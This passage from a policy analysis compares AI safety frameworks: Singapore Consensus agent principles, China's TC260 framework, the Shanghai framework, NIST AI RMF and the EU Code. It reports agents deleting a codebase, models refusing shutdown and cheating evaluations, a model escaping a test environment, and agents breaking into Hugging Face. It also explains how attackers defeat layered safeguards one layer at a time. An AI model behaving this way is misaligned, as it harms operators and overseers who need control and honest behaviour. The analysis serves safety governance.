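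A single fault can also spread within a model. The Second Key Update describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. A developer who treated safe coding and safe advice as separate protections would have lost both through the same fine-tuning.

Attackers create a further problem because they don't choose their attacks at random. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which multiple layers were vulnerable to attacks designed to break each one. Suppose again that three independent layers each miss 10% of attempts. An attacker who relies on luck to get past all three at once will need 1,000 attempts on average. If he can tell which layer stopped him and keep the part of the attack that already works, he can defeat them one at a time in about 30 attempts on average, ten for each layer. A developer can make this harder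 by showing the same refusal message whichever layer blocks the request.

Some layers are probably much more independent than others. A program that screens DNA orders has no connection to the chatbot a customer used, so a prompt that fools the chatbot will not fool the screening. This independence is a good argument for including societal resilience in a plan. If a company trains a chatbot's refusals and a filter on the same examples, they are more likely to fail together.

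### Whether assessors can measure the layers

The calculations above start from known failure rates, which developers rarely have for real attacks. In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues report important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world. Models change quickly, and safeguards are hard to test under realistic conditions and have few shared measures for comparing them.

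Measuring the layers together is harder than measuring each one. A few hundred attacks are enough for a reasonable estimate of a 10% failure rate, but to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of attacks get past all the layers, testers would need about 3,000 representative attacks with no successes. Testing each layer separately takes fewer attacks, but multiplying the results gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently, and separate tests cannot show whether they do.

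Testers could instead send the same attacks to every layer and record which attacks each layer misses. If the filter and the model's refusals miss mostly the same attacks, they share a weakness. This is more useful than three separate success rates, although it still covers only attacks that the testers thought of. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus suggest research on how likely several control strategies are to succeed when combined.

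So this premise is the weakest of the three. The case for using several safeguards doesn't depend on it, because even without exact failure rates, a company can know that adding a different kind of safeguard will usually help. But the company needs those rates to judge when it has enough safeguards, so a safety case that multiplies failure rates to reach a very low risk should include evidence that the safeguards fail independently.

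### AI agents and the ten principles

AI agents, which can act without waiting for a person, show how the areas overlap. In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, which Casper and Mindermann cite as an early example of agents taking irreversible actions that their users had not anticipated. Work in any of the areas could help with such a case. Testers could measure how often an agent makes destructive mistakes, and engineers could confine it to a copy of the files. An operator could require approval before it deletes anything, and the company could keep backups that the agent cannot reach.

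The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes a Companion Report on Agentic Risk Management, which draws on input from leading developers and covers rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. Its ten principles are grouped by three stages in the life of an agent: design and development, testing and deployment, and operation and monitoring. The table matches each principle with the closest area, based on the usual meaning of the principle's name and on where the main 2026 report discusses the same subject.

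| Principle | Group in the Companion Report | Closest area | Why the match is imperfect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least privilege | Design and development | Development | Operators also have to enforce permissions while the agent runs |
| Traceable identity | Design and development | Societal resilience | Developers have to build the identity into the agent |
| Auditability | Design and development | Risk assessment | The records come from development and control |
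| Validated deployment | Testing and deployment | Development | The decision to deploy also depends on risk assessment |
| Adversarial resilience | Testing and deployment | Development | A fairly good match |
| Multi-agent stability | Testing and deployment | None | It depends on agents that different companies build and run |
| Runtime assurance | Operation and monitoring | Control | Assurance also includes specification and design |
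| Interruptibility | Operation and monitoring | Control | Developers have to build an agent that lets people stop it |
| Legibility | Operation and monitoring | Control | The 2025 edition had this topic under development |
| Human oversight | Operation and monitoring | Control | A fairly good match |

In computer security, least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its task. An engineer can design an agent to ask for few permissions, but the company that uses the agent may grant it more and so remove the protection without changing the agent itself.

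Interruptibility also depends on decisions that developers make early. An operator can install an off-switch after release, but an agent that pursues a goal may have a reason to prevent anyone from using it. Research on corrigibility aims to ensure that a powerful agent lets an authorised person shut it down or change its goals. The 2025 edition of *The Singapore Consensus* places this research in its control area, although much of the work would have to happen during development.

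The two halves of the 2026 document put traceable identity in different areas. The Companion Report has it under design and development, while the main report discusses credentials for agents under societal resilience. Both placements make sense, because a developer has to give the agent a credential, but the credential is useful only if websites, banks and other services recognise it. The Companion Report has no group for societal resilience, even though the main report made it a separate area that year.

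Auditability and multi-agent stability fit the areas least well. An auditor investigating the deleted codebase would need a record of what the agent did and what its user asked for. Engineers must build the recording system, operators must keep it running, and assessors must know which records they will need. Auditability is therefore mainly a requirement that risk assessment places on the other areas.

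Multi-agent stability is difficult because nobody controls the whole system. If one company's agent buys goods and another's sells them, each may pass its own tests, but the two may still collude or set off a chain of mistakes when they interact. Casper and Mindermann discuss such problems under design, red-teaming and societal resilience. They report that researchers have found ways to make AI systems cooperate more reliably, but that developers have yet to apply them to frontier systems. The Companion Report also places multi-agent systems among the subjects with the least mature practices.

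Most of the imperfect matches arise because the principles describe properties that an agent should have, while the areas describe work that people do to make AI safer. One property often requires several kinds of work. The principles are therefore more useful as a checklist for a company that wants to use agents, and the areas are more useful to a funder who wants to know what research is missing.

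Neither list settles who is responsible for an agent. According to the 2026 edition, developers, the organisations that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source communities share responsibility, and none of them can ensure safety alone. Suppose a small firm rents a cloud server to run an agent that volunteers built on an open-weight model. The model's developer cannot switch the agent off. The cloud provider can stop the server but may not know what the agent is doing. The firm knows what it asked the agent to do but may have no staff who can tell why it did something else.

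## Frameworks that divide the work by type of risk

The Singapore Consensus has a separate area for each kind of work, so measures against a single harm, such as a biological attack, are spread across all the areas. A framework can also be organized by harm, with technical measures listed under each one. An official worried about biological attacks could then, in principle, find all the recommended measures under one entry.

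China's AI Safety Governance Framework is an official example. It comes from TC260, a committee that writes many of the country's technical standards for AI under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet and AI regulator. TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement of the latest version, the framework still classifies the risks first, then sets out technical responses, then adds wider governance measures.

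The framework is not legally binding, but it can lead to rules that are. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, conclude that it is mainly a roadmap for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers, although the first two versions also came out in English.

### The risks in version 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks in two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, and application risks come from how people use it.

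| Class | Group | Number of risks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | 6 | A model presents something false as fact |
| Inherent | Data | 4 | An attacker plants false material in the training data |
| Inherent | AI systems | 3 | Attackers exploit a flaw in a software toolkit |
| Application | Cyberspace | 5 | Office staff type confidential data into a chatbot |
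| Application | Real world | 3 | AI helps non-experts to make weapons |
| Application | Cognitive | 2 | Personalised content traps people in "information cocoons" |
| Application | Ethical | 3 | AI tries to seize control from humans |

Most application risks are harms, while most inherent risks are weaknesses that can lead to harm. If a medical chatbot invents a dose and a patient is injured by taking it, the invented dose is an inherent risk (unreliable output) and the injury is an application risk (a threat to personal safety). Bias also has an entry in both classes. Because the 26 entries overlap, a funder who split a budget equally among them would pay for some problems twice.

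The list is also much broader than the Singapore Consensus. It includes threats to "ideological security", the use of fake news in "cognitive warfare" and, among the inherent risks, the risk that other countries will use export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips and software. A chip shortage can hold back an industry or leave a system without spare parts, but it does not make a model more likely to harm anyone, so this entry has more to do with national security than with technical safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which probably explains some of the list's breadth.

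### How the measures attach to the risks

TC260 proposes 21 technical countermeasures, and a table at the end of the document pairs each risk with at least one of them. It also proposes ten governance measures, which it attaches to groups of risks:

| Risks | Governance measures |
| --- | --- |
| Models and algorithms | Research on explainability; a system for responsible research and use |
| Data | Rules on data security and personal information |
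| AI systems | Supply chain security; shared information about threats, and emergency response |
| All application risks | Management by category and level of risk; ways to trace AI services and label their output; training for specialists; public education, industry self-regulation and public complaints; international cooperation |

This framework classifies explainability research, which studies how a model reaches its decisions, as a governance measure, although most definitions would count it as technical work. The framework mostly uses "technical" for what a developer or provider should do now, and it assigns the government to organise the research that would let them do better.

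Management by category and level of risk is the measure that affects companies most directly. TC260 wants developers to register any system whose computing and reasoning capacity passes a threshold, or that is used in certain industries, and to protect it from design through maintenance. The document does not set the threshold.

Version 1.0 ends with guidelines for four groups: developers, service providers, users in sensitive fields such as government and health, and the general public. Under these guidelines, for example, developers should be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version, which would help a company if an update made its chatbot start flattering people.

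### One risk from entry to countermeasure

TC260 lists biological weapons under real-world risks, in an entry on the misuse of "dual-use" technologies, which have both peaceful and military uses. It is concerned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

The table lists two technical countermeasures for this entry. Providers should limit a system to the services its users need and remove features that people might abuse. They should also get better at tracing what people ultimately use the system for. A bank's chatbot, for example, does not need to answer questions about growing viruses, and the provider of a general chatbot could look for customers who seem to be working on a pathogen. The five governance measures for application risks also apply.

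TC260 tells developers to exclude sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training, but it classes this as a response to data risks. The table pairs the measure with harmful training content and data leakage, not with weapons. An official who looked up the weapons entry would miss it, even though data filtering is one of the most durable safeguards.

The second version makes the connection clearer. It describes a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of these weapons, and Sheehan and Singer report that the proposed countermeasures include excluding sensitive training data. The second version also warns that terrorists could gain knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and uses them to write its answer. Filtering the training data does not prevent this, because the model can still use a passage it is given.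 A developer would also need to restrict what the system can look up.

### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

Version 2.0 has a third class, derivative risks, for the wider effects of large-scale AI use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, gives job losses, pressure on energy supplies and threats to education as examples. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* also attributes all three classes to version 1.0, but the official English text of that version has only two.

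Version 2.0 also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. The same model could therefore get a low grade when one shop uses it and a high grade when a national hospital network does. The guidelines now follow the stages in a system's life instead of addressing separate groups of people.

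The treatment of loss of control has changed the most. In 2024, loss of control was the last of the ethical risks, described as a possibility "in the future" that AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The only technical countermeasure for it was emergency controls for AI in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. Those controls might help a power company but would not address an agent that escaped from a developer's computers.

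In 2025 the committee added an appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with human control and calls for people to keep the final decision. It also proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates.

By 2026 the committee was treating loss of control as a practical problem with current products. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, describes version 3.0 in detail. The document now lists AI agents and robots separately among the application risks, and it discusses models that cheated in evaluations and refused to shut down. An appendix calls for organisations to give each agent an identity and as few permissions as possible, and to have a person approve high-risk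 actions. When an agent is no longer needed, the organisation should cancel its credentials and stop any processes it left running. Zerkalo.az's *Китай разворачивает новую систему кибербезопасности на базе ИИ* adds that the agent risks include excessive permissions, malicious instructions and leaked credentials.

Several of these controls closely resemble the principles for agents in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, although the Consensus divides the field by kind of work. The controls should help most when an agent makes a mistake or an attacker hijacks it. An agent that resists its operators is harder to control, because it may look for ways around the approval step or use someone else's credentials.

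The committee was slower to address the risks of open-weight models. Of these risks, version 1.0 covers only the danger that a flaw in one model will pass to others built on it, and it encourages open-source AI as a way to make supply chains more secure. In version 2.0 the committee warned that open models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", which Sheehan and Singer describe as part of the first authoritative Chinese discussion of such risks.

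The only proposed countermeasure was to strengthen the assessment of security flaws that spread from one model to another. This could protect a company that unknowingly builds on a faulty model, but it would not stop a criminal from fine-tuning a sound model to write malware. Sheehan and Singer call the response unsatisfying.

One reason for the caution may be that Chinese developers have increasingly promoted open-weight models. They can also point to benefits. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to investigate the July 2026 break-in after more restricted American models proved less useful. But the same article also reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, escaped a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute.

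### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institution, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It also begins with types of risk, but it concentrates on catastrophic ones and sets out when developers of general-purpose models should act.

According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each risk has a yellow line, which gives early warning, and a red line, which marks an unacceptable level. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight before continuing. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or public release.

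*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) introduces the yellow line as a complement to company safety frameworks such as Anthropic's. Models below the line need only basic tests, while those above it need more rigorous assurance. The Shanghai framework gives a developer a rule for deciding whether to go ahead, so it is closer to a company safety framework than to TC260's document, which gives a ministry a broad view of what could go wrong.

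The rule depends on the quality of its tests. One of the biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the prescribed tests include WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test whose flaws O'Brien and colleagues had to work around. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that even a sound written test would not show whether a model helps novices in a laboratory. A developer could use a high score as a yellow line, but would need other evidence to show that the model had crossed the red line.

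*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the scheme to leading models in seven risk areas. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow lines for hacking or uncontrolled AI research and development. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they were effective at changing people's minds. The tests predate models such as Claude Mythos Preview, so the hacking result is probably out of date.

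Concordia AI later wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2. That framework's advice to combine data filtering with other safeguards is a more useful response to malicious fine-tuning than the one in version 2.0 of the national framework. Z.AI has a commercial interest in the continued release of open models, but it also knows what their developers can realistically do.

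### Three classes in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report divides risks into three classes by how the harm comes about. Misuse is when someone deliberately causes harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Malfunctions are unintended failures, from false answers to loss of control. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI, even if every system works as intended, and include effects on jobs and people's autonomy.

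The same harm can therefore have very different neighbours in the two schemes:

| Harm | International AI Safety Report | China's version 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help with biological weapons | Misuse | Application risk (real world) |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Misuse | Application risk (cyberspace) |
| False answers | Malfunction | Inherent risk (models and algorithms) |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Application risk (ethical) |
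| Disruption to employment | Systemic risk | Application risk (ethical) |
| Export restrictions on chips | No separate entry | Inherent risk (AI systems) |

In 2025 the Chinese scheme added derivative risks, which brought it closer to the Report because that class largely corresponds to the Report's systemic risks. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

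The Report's classes better indicate what kind of response might work. Checking customers' identities can reduce misuse but doesn't prevent malfunctions, and no change to a single model will determine what happens to employment. But the cause of a harm isn't always clear. An agent that deletes a company's files may have made a mistake, which is a malfunction, or followed an instruction that an attacker hid in an email, which is misuse. The company may not know which happened until it investigates, and it needs the same backups in either case.

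### What a list of risks reveals and what it misses

The main advantage of pairing risks with measures is that anyone can look for gaps. Sheehan and Singer could easily compare the risk of malicious open models with its countermeasure and see that the response was weak. It is just as easy to see that version 1.0 has only one countermeasure for uncontrollable AI. A reader of the Singapore Consensus would have to search several areas to find out how much work addresses either problem.

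However, a risk with a listed countermeasure may still be unaddressed. The table in version 1.0 pairs the use of AI in cyberattacks with a mechanism that protects models from tampering, but a criminal who asks an ordinary model for malicious code does not need to tamper with it. For accidents involving self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, the only technical countermeasure listed is tracing the end use of AI to prevent things like the manufacture of weapons. That entry may be a mistake. Someone still has to check whether each measure would reduce the risk it is paired with, and by how much.

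A more basic difficulty is repetition, because many techniques work against several risks. Version 1.0 lists one countermeasure, secure development standards, beside five of the six risks from models and algorithms. If a government set a separate budget for each of those risks, a laboratory that wanted to make models more robust could apply to five budgets for the same project, or each budget holder might leave it to the others.

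This repetition is manageable because the same table can also be sorted by measure. That would help a funder see which techniques address many risks, and these may be better investments than techniques that address only one. The International AI Safety Report mostly avoids the repetition by discussing risk management in a separate part, but readers then have to make more of the connections between risks and measures themselves.

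Unlisted harms are harder to deal with. None of the 26 risks in version 1.0 clearly covers a chatbot that flatters a user until he becomes dependent on it. The guidelines call on providers to prevent harm to users' mental health, but no listed risk or technical countermeasure corresponds to this. Version 2.0 added emotional dependence on AI, but it came out five months after the trouble with GPT-4o. A scheme based on kinds of work is better suited to such harms, because developers can validate a chatbot against users' needs without naming every way it could fail them.

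*PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) makes a stronger version of this objection. It argues that people who define danger case by case can never finish, because harmful outputs, wordings and contexts are unlimited, and many are discovered only after the harm has occurred. It proposes limiting the patterns of reasoning that produce harmful outputs instead. The argument works best against rules about particular outputs, such as instructions for making a certain drug. A broad entry like "cyberattacks" also covers methods that nobody has invented yet, but it gives engineers less precise guidance.

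One defense of lists is that they can be revised. China has published three versions of its list in just over two years, and each revision has added risks that had become more pressing. A list can also include a risk before a major incident occurs. China's list included uncontrollable AI in 2024, nearly two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although the countermeasure was weak.

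Revising the framework has done little to settle priorities, though. Sheehan and Singer consider it an open question how the Communist Party ranks the nearly thirty risks in Version 2.0. They note that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far. The five grades help a regulator decide which uses of AI need the most attention, but a funder can't use them to decide whether to spend more on reducing the risk from biological weapons or from information cocoons.

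Turning a new entry into practice also takes time. The committee published a draft plan for technical standards four months after version 1.0, and some of the resulting standards, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect the following year. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. A mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents was still being drafted in September 2026, when version 3.0 added a separate entry for agents.

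## Frameworks that divide the work by management task or legal duty

Some frameworks start with which organisation has to act and by what date. Pairing every risk with a countermeasure leaves this open. These frameworks divide the work into tasks an organisation has to do, such as testing a model before release or reporting an accident within a few days, and they include research only as a means of doing those tasks. Neither of the two main examples has a top-level part for interpretability, for instance. A company that follows them would fund interpretability work only if it needed evidence that a model had no hidden abilities.

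One of the two frameworks is a voluntary American guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and the other is a European code, backed by law, for the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

### The four functions of the NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, after working on it for 18 months with more than 240 organisations. According to NIST's overview, *AI Risk Management Framework*, it covers the design, development, use and evaluation of AI, so both the company that trained a chatbot's model and a hospital that buys the chatbot can use the framework. It defines a process for managing risk and lets each organisation choose its controls, according to arc42's *NIST AI RMF*.

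The process has four functions, which *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* breaks down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. The examples in the table are for a hospital that wants a chatbot to summarise patients' notes.

| Function | What the organisation does | Example of technical work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | Builds a culture of managing risk | Software that logs which version of the model staff use and whether its safeguards are on |
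| Map | Establishes the context and describes the risks | Tracing where a wrong summary could change someone's treatment |
| Measure | Analyses and assesses the risks | Testing how often the summaries leave out an allergy |
| Manage | Ranks the risks and acts on them | A program that checks each summary against the patient's list of allergies |

The map and measure functions together correspond roughly to risk assessment in the Singapore Consensus. The manage function covers most of the other three areas, including data filtering, content filters and offline backups. This grouping suits the hospital, which only wants to reduce the risk, but a funder could not use the four functions to find out which kinds of research lack money.

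Measurement is more prominent here than in the Singapore Consensus, which no longer has a heading for it. NIST is a measurement agency, and some of its recent work would help with the third function. In July 2026 it launched a programme that tests models on sequestered data, which developers do not get to see. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft list of known types of attack on AI agents and ways to mitigate them, so that later standards can use the same terms. In the draft, "super intelligence" simply means "artificial intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order told US agencies to replace the second term with the first.

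*America's AI Action Plan* ordered a revision of the framework in July 2025, and *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) reports that NIST is removing certain language but keeping the four functions. NIST says the revision is still in progress, so the 2023 text still stands. The agency has also added profiles, which apply the framework to a particular technology or industry. The July 2024 profile for generative AI gives organisations that divide their work by task a list of 12 risks they need to consider, including false statements, breaches of privacy and information about weapons.

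### Whom the EU Code covers

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act places extra legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act uses the phrase for large-scale risks from the most advanced models, including help with a biological weapon. The International AI Safety Report uses the phrase differently and classifies such help as misuse.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it, and only one of its three chapters, Safety and Security, deals with systemic risk. Bengio chaired one of that chapter's working groups, which helps explain why the chapter resembles the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus.

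Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta or Alibaba. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

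CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may indicate what countries outside Europe will expect of frontier developers.

### What the ten commitments require

A signatory first writes a safety framework (Commitment 1). The framework must define risk tiers, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The company reviews the framework at least once a year, records how and why it has changed, and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. Companies can still move the threshold for a tier when a model approaches it, but they have to explain the change to the AI Office.

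Next, the company identifies the risks of a particular model (Commitment 2). It compiles its own list, adds several risks that the Code specifies for every company, and writes scenarios for each. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects providers to address harms including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

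For each risk, the company then gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity (Commitment 3). The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The analysis continues after release, when the company has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing what they find, or train on their tests without permission. An exception applies to models that are no riskier than one the company has already shown to be safe.

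The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable (Commitment 4). Its risk tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin and justify these choices. If the risk is not acceptable, it may not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the analysis. The Code does not set the acceptable level of risk, so two companies could justify different levels and both comply.

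The Code divides safeguards between two commitments. Commitment 5 covers safeguards that act on the model's behaviour, which must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. The Code's examples range from filtering training data to staged release. Commitment 6 covers safeguards that protect the model from theft. A company is exempt from Commitment 6 if anyone can already download a more capable model, since a thief would gain little.

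Before releasing a model, the company must send the AI Office a Model Report (Commitment 7). The report contains the specification, the test results with at least five random samples from each relevant test, the company's reasons for believing the risk is acceptable, and what could make those reasons invalid. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

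Commitment 8 concerns the company's staff and bars the executive who monitors risk from also running research or product development, much as Campos and colleagues recommended. Commitment 10 covers keeping records and publishing summaries.

Commitment 9 sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident:

- two days if the model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
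- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model that copies itself out of the company's computers
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or for a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights

If a flattering chatbot contributed to a user's breakdown, its developer would have 15 days to report it. All of these deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time. Samwald and colleagues' code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police reports, the press and social media.

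Nearly all of this belongs to risk assessment, development or control. Societal resilience is almost absent, apart from a few examples such as tools for identifying AI agents. Dividing the work by duty causes this gap, because the EU can hold a developer responsible for its model but hardly for whether a hospital has backups.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines. Help Net Security puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the rules began to apply, SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives 2027 as the start of enforcement.

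The first formal requests for information went out that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and asked about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

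By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and journalists were asking what the Commission could do about it. A spokesman replied on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

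The break-in exposed a gap in the law, or at least a disagreement about it, because the agents were taking part in a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach, and that some of them think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

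The Code is broader than either reading, because signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. But the Commission's power to punish them comes from the Act, so if a court agreed with the lawyers, that part of the commitment would probably be unenforceable.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. In November Virkkunen still described opening an investigation as a possible next step, although several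 outlets had written in October that the EU was investigating the two companies.

### One model release under both frameworks

Suppose a company has trained a model that is better at hacking and biology than its last one, and wants to sell it as a chatbot and an agent. The company would follow much the same steps under both frameworks.

| Step | NIST function | EU commitment | Technical result needed | What science cannot yet supply |
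| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the risks | Map | 2 | Scenarios for each route to harm | Assurance that no important route is missing |
| Test the model | Measure | 3 | Scores from testers who try as hard as an attacker would | Proof that a low score means a lack of ability |
| Decide whether to proceed | Manage | 4 | A threshold and a safety margin, with reasons for both | A measured link between scores and the probability of harm |
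| Add safeguards | Manage | 5 and 6 | Evidence that the safeguards survive attacks | Failure rates against real attackers |
| Respond to an incident | Manage | 9 | Logs, and an account of the cause | A reliable explanation of why the model acted as it did |

The main difference is who sees the answers. Under the NIST framework, a company can set a threshold, decide that its model is below it and tell nobody, whereas in Europe it has to give the AI Office its reasons in writing.

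Those reasons are hardest to give for the threshold itself. Say the company sets a tier at 60% on a test of hacking skill, and the new model scores 45%. The 15-point margin has to allow for testers who did not get the best out of the model and for people who later find better ways to use it. The Code suggests looking at how accurate earlier assessments were. If the company's last three models gained 5, 8 and 20 points in the year after release, a 15-point margin would have been enough for only two of them. The company could collect such evidence, although three models would not provide much.

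It would still not show that 60% is the right place for the tier. The company would also need to know how much more likely a serious attack becomes when a model scores 60% instead of 50%, and no one has measured this. Companies are therefore signing justifications for their tiers although experts do not yet know how to justify them. In July 2026, a year after the Code required these justifications, Casper and Mindermann still listed practical thresholds for unacceptable biological risk as a research priority.

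Evaluation awareness causes a similar problem for testing. The Code counts it as deception if a model detects an evaluation and underperforms, and it requires tests that are at least state of the art. A company can meet that requirement and still be unsure whether its model behaved normally during the tests.

The company's final report on an incident must include a root cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that produced them. Good logs would contain the outputs, but the factors are much harder to identify because researchers often cannot explain why a model did something. The Code allows for this by letting companies record what they do not know.

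American officials have also found gaps here. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, a NIST report on a workshop with more than 400 participants concluded that the usual procedures for responding to computer incidents "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. One reason is that agents may fail faster than people can react. Another is that a secure system, with no intruder to expel, can still do harm through a bad decision.

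### Whether duties freeze immature methods

Building duties on science this unsettled may seem premature. Suppose a regulator had made WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test, compulsory for every new model. After the test's flaws came to light, companies would still have had to report the results until someone amended the rule, and they would have had little reason to pay for a better test that the rule did not recognise. Staff who could have been looking for real dangers would have spent their time on the compulsory test.

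This is a good argument against rules that name a method, and both frameworks mostly avoid such rules. The NIST framework prescribes a process, and the Code ties many of its duties to the state of the art, which changes over time. Under the Code, a company that relied on WMDP-Bio alone would fall short as soon as a clearly better test was available. Samwald and colleagues also want companies to get credit for achieving equal or better safety by more efficient means.

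A weakness of the Code's flexible wording is that it gives companies some influence over the standard they have to meet. Safeguards, unlike tests, need only be "appropriate", and the Code's glossary says that best practice can be enough for that. It defines best practice as whatever the providers of these models accept as working best, so a useful safeguard that all of them neglect is not best practice.

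The Code also makes at least one debatable choice binding. Companies must define its tiers by what a model can do, and they may add estimates of risk but not substitute them. This approach suits hacking and biology, but it suits tendencies such as flattery much less and would be of little use against a gradual transfer of influence to AI. Companies may use other criteria for some risks, but not for those the Code specifies, and the Commission's list of those harms includes manipulation and loss of control.

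Supporters of duties can reply that duties create demand for better methods. A company that has to defend its safety margin every six months has a reason to fund research on margins, which it might otherwise leave to academics. There are early signs of this pressure. The Code cites a less legible chain of thought as an example of what a Model Report should mention. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission's questions in November also covered reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. To answer well, a company needs measurements like those that Davies and Bearman want published. It is too early to tell whether companies will respond to the questions with research or only with carefully worded replies.

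The other reply is stronger because it does not depend on new science. Casper and Mindermann write that many recent incidents "have been preventable with existing methods", and that better methods will not be enough without incentives and accountability for using them. They do not count the incidents, so "many" is a judgement. But the Hugging Face break-in supports their claim, since OpenAI was not running the monitor that might have caught its agents. Unlike more research on monitors, a duty to keep one running during risky tests might have changed that.

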